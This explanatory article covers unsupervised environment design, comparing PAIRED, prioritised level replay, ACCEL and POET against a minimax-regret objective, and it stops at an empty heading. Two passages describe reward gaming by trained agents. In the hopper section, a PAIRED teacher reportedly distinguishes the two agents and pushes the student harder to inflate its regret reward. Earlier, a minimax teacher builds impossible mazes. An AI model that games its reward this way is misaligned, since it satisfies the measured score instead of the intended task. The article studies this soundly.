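# Do self-generated training curricula have a fixed objective? Minimax regret, PAIRED, prioritised level replay, ACCEL and POET

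## What is a self-generated curriculum, and what would count as its objective?

In machine learning, a curriculum is an ordered series of training tasks. A program produces a self-generated curriculum while the learner trains, so that later tasks depend on what the learner can already do. Much of this research is in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Four well-known methods differ in how they find the next task. PAIRED (2020) trains a network to build tasks on which a second agent outscores the learner. Prioritised level replay (2021) draws tasks at random and returns to those on which the learner seems to have most left to learn. ACCEL (2022) makes small edits to such tasks. POET (2019) creates obstacle courses for a simulated walker by varying existing ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard.

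The student is the agent being trained. The teacher is whatever chooses or builds the tasks, whether a trained network, a selection rule or an evolutionary procedure. Because the tasks keep changing, it is not obvious whether the student and teacher together optimise a single objective. The answer depends on what counts as an objective.

### Levels and the space they come from

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor just below one. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Most of the environments discussed here are partially observable, meaning that each observation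 reveals only part of the state. An agent in such an environment often has to combine its observations over time, typically with a recurrent neural network (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*).

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes place in a single environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the designer supply an environment with some parameters left unspecified, formalised as an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. A UPOMDP has the usual actions, observations, states, rules for how states change and what the agent sees, reward function and discount factor, plus a set Θ of free parameters. Choosing a value θ from Θ gives one fully specified task. Researchers now call that task a level, a term from games, and call Θ the level space.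 The original definition lets the parameters change at every time step, which is useful for modelling a robot under varying forces, but in the cases below θ can be treated as constant through an episode.

The running example is a maze from the same paper. The grid is 15 by 15 tiles with a solid wall around the border, leaving 169 tiles free. The teacher places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The student has to find the goal, and sees only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction it faces. Each θ is one arrangement of start, goal and walls. Θ is finite, but it contains more than 10^47 arrangements, so no training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

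In unsupervised environment design (UED), the designer supplies a space of levels, and the problem is to automatically produce a distribution over them that suits the current student. Dennis and colleagues represent a solution as a function Λ that takes the student's policy and returns a distribution over levels. The simplest such function is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random regardless of the policy. Other choices of Λ depend on the policy, and training then follows what Jiang describes as a path through the task space.

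### Regret, and three rules for choosing a policy

Suppose two students finish training, and each beats the other on some mazes. Which is better? If the designer knew how often each maze would turn up in use, the expected return would settle the matter. Decision theorists call the case without any such probabilities complete ignorance, and they have several rules for it. The one that matters most here rests on regret. Writing U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ,

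$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

Regret is the best return that any policy could get on the level, minus the student's return there. In the maze, a student that reaches the goal at step M out of at most T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and a student that never reaches it earns zero. With T = 250 and no discounting, a student that arrives after 100 steps earns 0.64. If the shortest route takes 25 steps, the best possible return is 0.91, so that student's regret is 0.27. A student that never reaches the goal has a regret of 0.91. If walls seal off the goal, every policy earns zero, so regret is zero and a teacher that maximises regret gains nothing by building impossible mazes.

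The comparison policy in this definition may work in only one maze, such as a fixed sequence of turns that leads straight to the goal. A student that must first look around can do worse than this policy however well it has trained. The part of that gap that no single policy can remove across all levels is irreducible regret. The definition also requires the best policy for every level, which nobody has for a hard task. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, call exact regret infeasible in practice for this reason, and working methods use a score they can compute instead.

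This literature repeatedly uses three rules for choosing a policy when the probabilities of the levels are completely unknown. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is to treat all levels as equally likely and choose the policy with the highest average return. Abraham Wald's maximin rule is to choose the policy whose worst return is highest. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies these rules to three policies on three levels.

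| Policy | Return on levels 1, 2, 3 | Lowest return | Average return | Regret on levels 1, 2, 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | **3** | 3 | 3, 9, 4 | 9 |
| B | 6, 12, 0 | 0 | **6** | 0, 0, 7 | 7 |
| C | 2, 8, 7 | 2 | 5.67 | 4, 4, 0 | **4** |

The best available returns on the three levels are 6, 12 and 7, and subtracting each row's returns from these gives the regrets. If we must choose A, B or C without mixing them, A is best under maximin, B under the average and C under minimax regret. The levels and policies are the same in all three cases, so which policy is best depends on the rule chosen.

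Savage set out the regret rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book on statistical decisions. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Savage defined the loss from an act as the most one could have earned in the true state minus what one did earn, and complained that Wald had not distinguished this from negative income. Savage thought the negative-income version was absurdly pessimistic because it might allow no amount of evidence to change the decision. Milnor (1951) then studied the competing criteria axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*, which appeared in print in 1954. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, cites Savage and Milnor as the sources of the modern rule.

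Milnor's title reflects Wald's idea that a statistician who does not know the true state of the world can act as if Nature had picked it to do the most harm. Nature presumably has no such aim, but in environment design a real opponent chooses the levels. Dennis and colleagues matched each rule to a way of generating levels: domain randomisation with Laplace, a teacher that minimises the student's return with Wald, and PAIRED, whose teacher maximises the student's regret, with Savage.

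They also gave two examples of how the older rules go wrong when success and failure are clearly distinct. In the first, one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, while another earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, where no policy can succeed. Maximin chooses the policy that never succeeds, because its worst score is one point higher. In the second example, one policy earns a passing 75 on all five levels, while each of five rivals earns 100 on four levels and fails outright on the other. The rivals average 80, so the average rule prefers them, even though the first policy passes every level. Minimax regret chooses the better policy in both examples.

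Under minimax regret, adding a poor policy can change the choice among the others. If we add to the table a policy D with returns of 12, 0 and 0, it is a poor choice by all three rules, with a lowest return of 0, an average of 4 and a largest regret of 12. But it raises the best available return on level 1 from 6 to 12, so the largest regret of C becomes 10 while that of B stays at 7, and minimax regret now picks B. Giocoli recounts that this feature led many to attack the rule as paradoxical. Savage replied that a group looking for a compromise might reasonably behave this way. For a training method, minimax regret is a fixed function only once the designer has fixed the set of admissible policies as well as the levels and the reward. A larger network that can do something new on one level may therefore shift the target on all of them.

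### What could stay fixed while the tasks change

The first reason to call these processes open-ended is how they look from outside. A beginning student gets short, nearly empty mazes, and after months of simulated practice it gets long, winding ones, though no list of tasks existed at the start. Jiang describes such curricula as presenting tasks at the frontier of the student's ability until no such tasks remain, or forever if the task space has unlimited complexity.

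On the other side, the rule that changes the tasks may never change. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) puts the framework in a convenient form: the teacher picks levels to maximise a utility that depends on both the student's policy and the level. If that utility is a constant, the result is domain randomisation. If it is regret, the level with the highest value moves around as the student learns, since the policy is one of the two inputs. The function itself stays where it was. Mead and colleagues accordingly write the whole enterprise as one expression,

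$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta),$$

in which the student minimises and the teacher maximises. Seen this way, the curriculum is the visible trace of a search for a single policy, much as the successive guesses of a root-finding program are all different and all serve one equation.

These two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A process can produce new mazes for as long as anyone cares to run it and still be minimising one function throughout, because 10^47 levels are not going to run out. So novelty alone is no evidence against a fixed objective. (Whether novelty is enough to make a process open-ended depends on the definition, and there are several.)

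The claim that a self-generated curriculum has a fixed objective requires a fixed meta-objective, which is a function of the student's policy, defined before training, that the student and teacher together are supposed to optimise. Largest regret over Θ is such a function. Often no line of the algorithm computes the meta-objective. It is then an implicit objective, which training may advance without representing it.

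The words "defined before training" matter because it is easy to construct a function that fits a teacher's behaviour. If a teacher responds only to the student's current policy, the return each policy would earn on the levels that teacher would set for it is a definite function of the policy. Dennis and colleagues proved that in a finite UPOMDP, some choice of Λ reproduces any ranking of deterministic policies that meets two conditions, as nearly every sensible ranking does. If one policy's worst return is higher than another's best, the ranking must not place the second policy above the first. It must also treat two policies as equal if both earn the same return on every level.

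If the existence of a function were enough to give a teacher an objective, every such teacher would have one and the question would be trivial. The student also usually trains to do better on its current levels, and its updates don't account for how the teacher will respond. Those updates therefore don't necessarily increase the function that someone has written down as the student's objective.

### Three tests

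A claim that a curriculum has a fixed objective can mean at least three things, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

The resting-point test is whether the points at which the process would stop are optimal for some function named in advance. These points are Nash equilibria, states of a game in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. At equilibrium, the student cannot lower its regret on the levels it is getting, and the teacher cannot find levels with higher regret for that student. Whether the test is met is a matter of proof, and the main evidence is the theorems that link equilibrium to minimax regret. These theorems describe the process at rest, but Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may not always converge.

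The convergence test therefore checks whether training tends to move towards those points from many starts and after disturbances. It draws on Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly moving an estimate x downhill on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps begin to correct it and the program reaches the same answer, provided the new estimate is still in the basin. A negative estimate leads to minus the square root of two instead, and a very large one makes the steps overshoot. Billiard balls in motion don't correct for disturbances in this way,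 so if someone moves one of them a few inches, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else.

Flint's account suits curricula well because it applies to the whole system, without requiring us to identify which part does the optimising or to find the objective in the student or the teacher. We would test whether runs with different random seeds reach a similarly low worst-case regret, and whether a run returns to it after someone scrambles the student's weights or deletes the teacher's stored levels. A low final regret in one run would be weak evidence. The target set also has to be small compared with the basin, because otherwise reaching it would be little evidence of optimisation.

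Finally, a proposed function passes the prediction test if an observer can use it to predict which tasks the teacher will generate. If the objective is regret, someone who could measure regret on every maze should be able to predict, at least roughly, which mazes will come next. A function that correctly describes the final policy but can't be used to predict the curriculum would explain less than its supporters tend to suggest.

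The table above shows that a curriculum can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the student chooses at random between policies, playing B with probability 4/11 and C with probability 7/11. Its expected regret is then 28/11, about 2.55, on each of the three levels. That is below the worst case of 4 for C alone, and no mixture has a lower worst case. Suppose also that the teacher sets level 3 with probability 4/11 and levels 1 and 2 the rest of the time. Neither side can then gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Because the equilibrium minimises the largest expected regret, the resting-point test supports a fixed objective.

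Suppose the teacher and student take turns, each making its best reply to the other's last move. When the student plays C, the teacher sets level 1 or 2, where regret is 4. The student switches to B, which is best on both levels. The teacher then sets level 3, where B has a regret of 7, and the student goes back to C. The cycle never ends, and the student's largest regret alternates between 4 and 7 without reaching 2.55. The equilibrium still exists and is still optimal, but this way of training does not reach it. Regret nevertheless predicts the teacher's moves almost perfectly, so this case passes the prediction test but fails the convergence test.

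The prediction test does worse at the equilibrium. To keep the student there, the teacher must use level 3 exactly 4/11 of the time, but it can divide the remaining 7/11 between levels 1 and 2 in any proportion, because the student's regret is the same on both. Even an observer who knew the objective exactly could not predict whether level 1 would ever appear.

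## How does PAIRED turn regret into training tasks?

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) rewards its teacher with an estimate of the student's regret. Dennis and colleagues designed it as a compromise between two simpler teachers, one that places everything at random and one that is rewarded when the student fails.

### Random mazes and impossible mazes

Randomly placed walls seldom form larger structures. If walls land at random on 50 of the 169 free tiles, the chance that twelve particular tiles in one row are all walls, leaving a single doorway, is about one in six million. Such a barrier could run along any of 22 interior rows and columns, with the doorway in any of 13 places, so roughly one random maze in 22,000 would contain one. A student trained on these mazes gets little practice at following a long wall to find the way round. Jaques and Dennis (2021),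 in *PAIRED*, illustrate this with a map of four rooms, where a student trained on random layouts can't find the goal because it never learned to walk around walls. Random mazes also don't get harder as the student improves.

An obvious remedy is to train the teacher as well, and to reward it with the negative of the student's average return. This is the minimax teacher, which corresponds to Wald's rule. The teacher can easily get the highest possible score by building a maze with no route to the goal, because the student's return is then zero, the lowest possible. Four walls around the goal are enough, or two if the goal is in a corner. In such a maze the student earns the same return whatever it does, so its training gets no information about which actions are better.

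### One round of training

PAIRED keeps the trained teacher and adds a third network, the antagonist, which plays the same levels as the student and provides evidence that they can be solved. (The paper calls the teacher the adversary and the student the protagonist.)

All three networks start with random weights. In each round, the teacher begins with an empty grid. At every step it receives the current grid, the step number and 50 random numbers that help it vary its mazes. It then picks a tile for the start, the goal or the next wall. A wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so the teacher can build a maze with fewer than 50 walls.

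The student and the antagonist then play the finished maze separately, several times each. They have the same architecture and the same narrow view of the grid. The gap between their returns becomes the teacher's reward. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates all three networks, and the next round begins with a new maze. The teacher gets its reward only after it has finished building. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that this makes it hard for the teacher to learn which of its many choices helped.

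In the published algorithm, the antagonist trains to widen the gap between its return and the student's, and the student trains to narrow it. Once the maze is built, neither can affect the other's return, so each can do this only by playing better. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried training both agents on the ordinary maze reward. This produced more complex behaviour, perhaps because the other agent's good and bad runs add noise to the regret reward that an agent can neither control nor observe. But for their transfer tests, they used agents trained on regret. The teacher's reward was the regret estimate in both cases.

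### The antagonist's best run

PAIRED puts the antagonist's best run in place of the best return that any policy could get. If the antagonist's runs on level θ earn returns $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and the student's runs earn $P_1, \dots, P_n$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}(\theta) = \max_i A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_j.$$

Suppose the antagonist earns 0.8, 0 and 0.6 in three runs, and the student earns 0.5, 0 and 0.4. The antagonist's best run is 0.8 and the student's average is 0.3, so the estimated regret is 0.5. Subtracting the student's average from the antagonist's average would give only 0.17, because the antagonist's failed run would lower its average even though another run earned 0.8. Dennis and colleagues found that using the best run made the teacher's reward less noisy and more accurate for mazes that are difficult but solvable. In their best maze runs, they also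 replaced any negative estimate with zero.

The same moves always have the same result in these mazes, so the antagonist's best run can't exceed the best possible return. Apart from chance variation in the student's runs, the estimate is therefore either right or too low, by an amount that depends on the antagonist. Mead and colleagues use mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. If neither agent has learned to use a key, both earn zero on such a maze. The estimated regret is then zero, as it is for a maze with no route, although the student's true regret may be large.

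A reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, made a more general objection: there is little reason to expect the antagonist to be closer to optimal than the student, so the regret estimate should be systematically wrong. The reviewer added that the paper didn't analyse how the two agents' learning interacts. Another reviewer asked how often the teacher and the antagonist coordinate, since the proof that the student ends up with a minimax regret policy assumes that they do.

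The locked doors show how the teacher and the antagonist could fail to coordinate. While the antagonist can't use keys, the teacher gains nothing by building mazes that need them, and while the teacher builds no such mazes, the antagonist has no chance to learn to use keys. Both could score higher by changing together, but neither gains by changing alone. The published algorithm depends on the antagonist in this way.

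Because of this dependence, the quantity that PAIRED's teacher is trained to maximise is not itself a fixed meta-objective, which would depend only on the student's policy. Suppose neither agent can solve a certain maze, and then the antagonist learns to solve it in 100 steps. The estimated regret for that maze rises from 0 to 0.64, although the student has not changed. The quantity would become a fixed meta-objective if the antagonist could always find the best possible run on any level the teacher might build.

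### Why the easiest unsolved maze comes first

If the reward function favours quick solutions, a teacher rewarded for regret does best by building the easiest maze that the student fails, rather than the hardest maze that is still solvable.

Jaques and Dennis explain this by imagining a perfect antagonist and a student that scores zero on everything. Regret then equals the antagonist's return. With the maze reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/250, a maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps has a regret of 0.964, and one that takes 100 steps has a regret of 0.64. The table shows how regret changes on three mazes as the student learns to solve them as quickly as the antagonist.

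| Steps the antagonist needs | Regret when the student fails all three | After the student masters the 10-step maze | After it also masters the 20-step maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0.964** | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.928 | **0.928** | 0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | **0.64** |

Once the student has mastered the shortest maze, the teacher gets no more reward from it, and the next shortest becomes the most rewarding. The teacher has to keep finding slightly harder mazes as the student improves, and this sequence of mazes is the curriculum. Dennis and colleagues compare it to the "zone of proximal development", a term from developmental psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can manage alone.

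The teacher could switch mazes before the student had mastered the 10-step one. If the student takes the shortest route in a fraction q of its runs on the 10-step maze and fails the rest, its regret there is 0.964 × (1 − q). Once q passes about 4%, this falls below 0.928, the regret on the 20-step maze if the student still fails every run there. A teacher that tracked regret exactly would then switch to the 20-step maze, and switch back once the student had improved enough on it. The two success rates would therefore rise more or less together. A real teacher learns only through gradual updates to its network, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that this makes it slow to respond to changes in the student.

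The preference for easy mazes is also rather weak between mazes of similar length. Each extra step lowers the antagonist's reward by only 0.0036, so the 10-step and 20-step mazes differ by 0.036. If each agent plays only a few runs, one lucky success by the student changes the regret estimate by much more. So we should expect the teacher to separate short mazes from long ones fairly reliably, but not to go through them in exact order of length.

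The order also depends on the reward function. If every solved maze earned a flat 1, with no discounting, a student that failed both the 10-step and the 100-step maze would have a regret of 1 on each, so regret alone would not favour the short one. Training would probably still begin with easy mazes, because an untrained antagonist wanders more or less at random and is much more likely to reach a nearby goal. At first, only easy mazes would produce a gap between the agents, but this would not guarantee that later mazes came in order of difficulty.

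### What the experiments found in 2020

If regret drives the teacher, the routes through its mazes should start short and get longer as the student improves. Dennis and colleagues tested this on the 15-by-15 grid. They compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, a minimax teacher, and a population version of minimax, training each method from five random seeds. In the population version, each episode matched one of three teachers with one of three students. This was their closest approximation to POET, whose code they considered too specific to its walking robot for a direct comparison.

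The main measure was solved path length, the length of the shortest route through the mazes that the student solved. PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short routes, and the number of walls and the route length both increased during training. Its solved path length grew to about 15. Students trained with the other three methods never learned to solve mazes with routes much longer than those that random placement produced.

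So the curriculum moved in the direction expected from the regret argument. This is only modest evidence for regret, because any teacher that raised the difficulty whenever the student succeeded would produce a similar curve. Dennis and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the longest solved paths, so the results show what the methods could do when tuned for this measure. Someone who tuned them less carefully might see less growth.

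They then tested the students on new maps with no further training. Each method had five students, and each student had ten attempts at each map. All the methods did well on simple maps that only changed the number of walls, although minimax was clearly worse than the others on the map with 50 walls. The differences were larger on maps that people had designed to be hard. On Labyrinth, a spiral, students trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for minimax and none for domain randomisation. On Maze, where dead ends force the student to turn back, PAIRED succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two in none. But 18% is only nine of 50 attempts, so one unusually good student could account for most of the successes.

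The comparison with domain randomisation was uneven. Jiang and colleagues, including Dennis, reported a year later that the random mazes in the 2020 experiments were limited to 25 walls, while PAIRED's teacher could place 50. When both methods could use 50 walls, domain randomisation did better than PAIRED. At this density, random mazes apparently had enough structure to teach students to navigate well, even though long barriers with a single doorway may be rare among them.

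Jiang and colleagues also ran domain randomisation and PAIRED with 25 walls, ten times each. After 250 million training steps, the average return over eight test maps was 0.4 for domain randomisation and 0.2 for PAIRED. PAIRED did slightly better on Labyrinth, with 0.3 against 0.2, and both scored 0.0 on Maze. The students saw a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and trained for far fewer than the 3 billion steps used in 2020, so this was not an exact repeat. Even so, the results undermine the 2020 evidence that random levels are inadequate for these mazes. The evidence against the minimax teacher held up better, since its students averaged 0.0 over the same eight maps.

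### Forces on a hopping robot

The other main experiment in 2020 used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A level is a sequence of extra torques, or twisting forces, that the teacher applies to the robot's joints at every time step. The robot first practised for 100 rounds without interference. The teacher's strength then rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's over 300 rounds.

A minimax teacher at full strength made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's teacher also reduced the reward, but it kept the task feasible without anyone having to limit its strength. When Dennis and colleagues changed the mass and friction in the simulation, the robots trained with PAIRED did better than those trained with minimax. This experiment compared PAIRED only with minimax, so it does not show whether random torques would have worked as well.

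The student and the antagonist received the same torques, and the teacher chose them knowing only the time step. These restrictions matter because the gap between the two agents' scores measures regret only if both face the same level. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsuccessful trial by the PAIRED team in which the teacher could change the resistance of a joint during an episode. The teacher appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the student and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap in their scores without producing a useful level for the student.

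The researchers never fully established how the teacher told the agents apart. The agents may have begun to move through different states, which would have let the teacher identify the one playing from its current state. The teacher in the published hopper experiment could not have distinguished them in this way, because it received no information about the robot's state.

### What the designer had already decided

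The teacher learned to build mazes without any examples, and some of them contained corridor-like passages that nobody had specified. But it could place only the elements the designers had chosen, which were one start, one goal and some walls, so it could never have learned to add a locked door or a moving obstacle. The reward function and the 250-step limit were also fixed.

The wall budget also limits path length, although PAIRED was probably well below that limit. Four barriers of twelve walls each, with doorways at alternate ends, use 48 walls and can force a route of 72 moves between opposite corners of the grid. The students' solved path length was only about 15, so something other than the budget must have limited the curriculum, such as training time or the difficulty of learning to build good mazes.

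The way the teacher builds mazes had a large effect on the curriculum. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that moved through the grid tile by tile, choosing whether to place the start, the goal, a wall or nothing at each one. This teacher could build a larger range of mazes because it could use as many walls as there were tiles, but it produced a much poorer curriculum, with solved path length reaching only about 2. The researchers suggest that an untrained teacher of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so both agents earn zero and can't learn, and the teacher gets no signal that would help it improve.

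PAIRED can be adapted to quite different kinds of tasks. Jaques and Dennis describe a modified version that trains an agent to fill in forms and navigate websites. Its teacher assembles web pages, starting with very few elements and later combining many. What the student learns still depends on the tasks the teacher can build. Jiang and colleagues warn that such methods can't be expected to prepare a student for a setting that the level space doesn't adequately represent, and that choosing the right parameters for a particular use can be difficult. A third NeurIPS reviewer had similarly complained that the original paper didn't discuss when PAIRED would not apply.

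## How do prioritised level replay and ACCEL build a curriculum by selection?

PAIRED's teacher has to learn to build mazes while the student learns to solve them. Prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL don't need a trained teacher, because they select levels by score. PLR selects from randomly drawn levels, and ACCEL mostly from edited copies of levels it has already kept.

### Replay by score and by age

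Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed PLR for simulators that create each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level, so PLR can return to a level without knowing how the simulator built it. Before each episode, PLR decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one. The student plays the level and trains on the result. PLR then scores the level and records which episode the student played it in.

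PLR's original score measures the size of the error in the student's predictions of its own returns. If the student solves a level only some of the time, its return is hard to predict and the error is large. The error is small on levels it always fails, because it learns to predict failure, and on levels it has mastered. The highest scores should therefore go to levels at the edge of the student's ability, even though PLR has no measure of difficulty.

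To choose a level for replay, PLR sorts the stored levels from the highest score to the lowest. If level i has position rank_i in this list, the student last played it in episode C_i, and the current episode is c, its chance of being the next replay is

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}.$$

The temperature β sets how strongly the first term favours the top ranks. The staleness weight ρ is the share of replays that PLR assigns by age alone. The table shows the resulting replay probabilities for three stored levels, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.1.

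| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Share by score | Share by age | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.545 | 0 | **0.491** |
| 2 | 10 | 0.273 | 0.25 | **0.270** |
| 3 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.75 | **0.239** |

Dividing 1, 1/2 and 1/3 by their sum gives the shares by score. The age term makes the lowest-ranked level noticeably more likely to be chosen, because the student has not played it for 30 episodes.

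The age term matters much more at the settings Jiang and colleagues preferred for their main experiments, where β was 0.1. This raises each weight to the tenth power, so the top-ranked level gets 99.9% of the score-based probability. With the same ages and ρ = 0.1, the three levels' replay probabilities become 0.899, 0.026 and 0.075. The level ranked third is now about three times as likely to be replayed as the level ranked second because it is older, so the division of replays among the levels below the top one depends mostly on age.

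PLR needs the age term because its scores go out of date. It updates a level's score only when the student plays that level, and the student changes in the meantime. A level that was far too hard thousands of episodes ago may now be within reach, but PLR would hardly ever replay it based on its old score alone. When Jiang and colleagues varied ρ, they found gains over uniform sampling only when PLR used both score and age.

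Minimax regret has no equivalent of this term. A teacher that maximised regret would replay only the levels with the highest regret, while PLR chooses a fixed share of its replays by age. Lowering the temperature brings the score term closer to a regret-maximising rule, provided that the scores track regret, but doesn't change the age term. The age term is a reasonable way to keep the scores accurate, and a teacher that knew the current regret of every level wouldn't need it. But it still affects what the student trains on, and in the later maze experiments, where ρ was 0.3, PLR chose about 30% of replays by age, regardless of regret.

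### A curriculum from a fixed set of levels

The first tests used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. The student trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels it had never seen. PLR could change only how often and in what order the 200 training levels came up. Compared with uniform sampling, PLR improved test returns significantly in 10 of the 16 games and raised the average normalised return by 28%.

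Procgen levels have no obvious order of difficulty, so Jiang and colleagues also used grid worlds whose levels fall into known difficulty classes. PLR was not given these classes, but it shifted replay probability towards the harder ones as training went on. In one of these environments, a useful curriculum took about 4,000 updates to appear. After that, a PLR student trained on only 6,000 levels did better on test levels than one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly four billion available. The published plots of difficulty each show a single randomly chosen run, so they give little idea of how reliable the progression is.

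### A generator and a curator

In 2021, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues described PLR and PAIRED as cases of dual curriculum design, in which a generator proposes new levels and a curator chooses which stored levels the student replays. PAIRED has a trained generator and no curator, PLR has a random generator and a curator, and domain randomisation has only a random generator.

PLR needs a level buffer of limited size because the supply of random levels is practically endless. Once the buffer is full, PLR replaces the stored level least likely to be replayed if the new level has a higher score. The maze experiments used a buffer of 4,000 levels.

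The group then replaced PLR's original score with approximations of regret and stopped the student from training on new random levels. In this version, called robust PLR, the student still plays each new level so that the curator can score it, but it learns only from replays. They made this second change because, in their analysis of equilibria, training on random levels can pull the student away from a minimax regret policy. When half of all episodes are replays, robust PLR discards half of the experience that ordinary PLR would learn from.

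REPAIRED combines the two approaches by using PAIRED's trained teacher as the generator. The student and the antagonist both play every new level without learning from it, and the gap between their returns trains the teacher. In the remaining episodes, each agent trains on levels from its own buffer.

The table compares the five methods on two sets of tests, with ten training runs per method. The maze column extends the earlier 25-wall comparison to the methods with replay, using the same eight test maps. The racing column gives the agents' average return on simulated versions of 20 Formula One tracks, after they trained on closed tracks built from 12 control points.

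| Method | Source of new levels | Levels the student trains on | Test mazes | Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Random | New | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | Trained network | New | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | Trained network | Stored | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | Random | New and stored | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | Random | Stored | **0.6** | **534** |

Well before 250 million training steps, both versions of PLR significantly outperformed the 2020 PAIRED students, which had trained for 3 billion. In racing, robust PLR beat ordinary PLR while using half as many gradient updates. Adding replay to PAIRED, which gives REPAIRED, improved results considerably in both mazes and racing, especially in racing, where PAIRED had collapsed. But REPAIRED only matched domain randomisation on the mazes and did worse in racing, so in these tests a trained generator, even with a curator, was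 no better than a random one.

The maze scores are probably slightly inflated for all the methods, because Jiang and colleagues chose their training settings partly by performance on three of the eight test maps. The advantage of selection depends on how good the random levels are. With 50 walls per maze and 500 million steps, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly all the test mazes.

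### How selection makes levels harder

The random generator does not change during training, so the average route through its mazes stays the same length. But the routes through the mazes that PLR replayed got steadily longer, and PAIRED's mazes took many more updates to reach similar route lengths. Jiang and colleagues call random search "surprisingly efficient" at finding increasingly complex levels when it is combined with a suitable curator.

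The number of mazes sampled helps explain this. Robust PLR uses about half of its 250 million steps on new random levels, and an episode lasts at most 250 steps, so it tries at least roughly half a million mazes. The buffer can keep fewer than one in a hundred of them. As in PAIRED, easy mazes lose their value once the student has mastered them, and longer mazes from the random draws replace them in the buffer. The curator therefore keeps different mazes as the student improves, even though new mazes are drawn from the same distribution throughout.

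However, PLR can only select levels that its generator draws, and some kinds are very rare. With 50 walls per maze, half a million draws would contain only about 23 mazes with a barrier across the whole grid and a single doorway, and the curator could keep them all. With 25 walls, only about one maze in 550 million would have this layout, so the generator would almost certainly never draw one for PLR to select.

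Regret can only partly predict PLR's curriculum, because PLR draws new mazes without regard to regret. Someone who knew the student's regret on every possible maze could predict which of the drawn mazes would stay in the buffer, to the extent that the scores track regret, but not which mazes would be drawn. PLR can select for high regret only among the mazes it has drawn, and the maze with the highest regret in the whole level space will probably never be one of them.

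### ACCEL edits the levels it keeps

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this limit by building new levels from old ones. ACCEL stands for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It keeps robust PLR's buffer and replay rule, and adds a step after each replay:

1. The student replays a stored level and trains on it.
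2. ACCEL makes a few random edits to a copy of the level.
3. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it.
4. ACCEL updates the score of the original and scores the copy, which enters the buffer if its score is high enough.

In a fraction of episodes, ACCEL instead takes a new level from a generator and scores it the way robust PLR does. For mazes, a generator that produces only empty rooms is enough. Each edit adds or removes a wall or moves the goal, and ACCEL makes five edits at a time.

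ACCEL doesn't have to edit every level it replays. Jiang describes a "batch" rule, which edits all the levels the student has just replayed, and a "hard" rule, which edits only those where the estimated regret is high and the student's return is low. The maze experiments used the hard rule. Editing a maze that is too difficult can make it easier or harder, so an edit may bring it within the student's reach.

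ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little. If so, high-regret levels are much easier to find by editing a known one than by searching the whole level space. The assumption fails for some edits. For example, if the only way to the goal is through a single doorway, one extra wall can make the level unsolvable and reduce the student's regret from nearly 1 to zero. Such cases do little harm if they are rare, because ACCEL scores each edited level before storing it. If they were common, most of the student's test episodes would be on levels that ACCEL then discarded, and the search would have little advantage over random draws.

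### From an empty room to a maze

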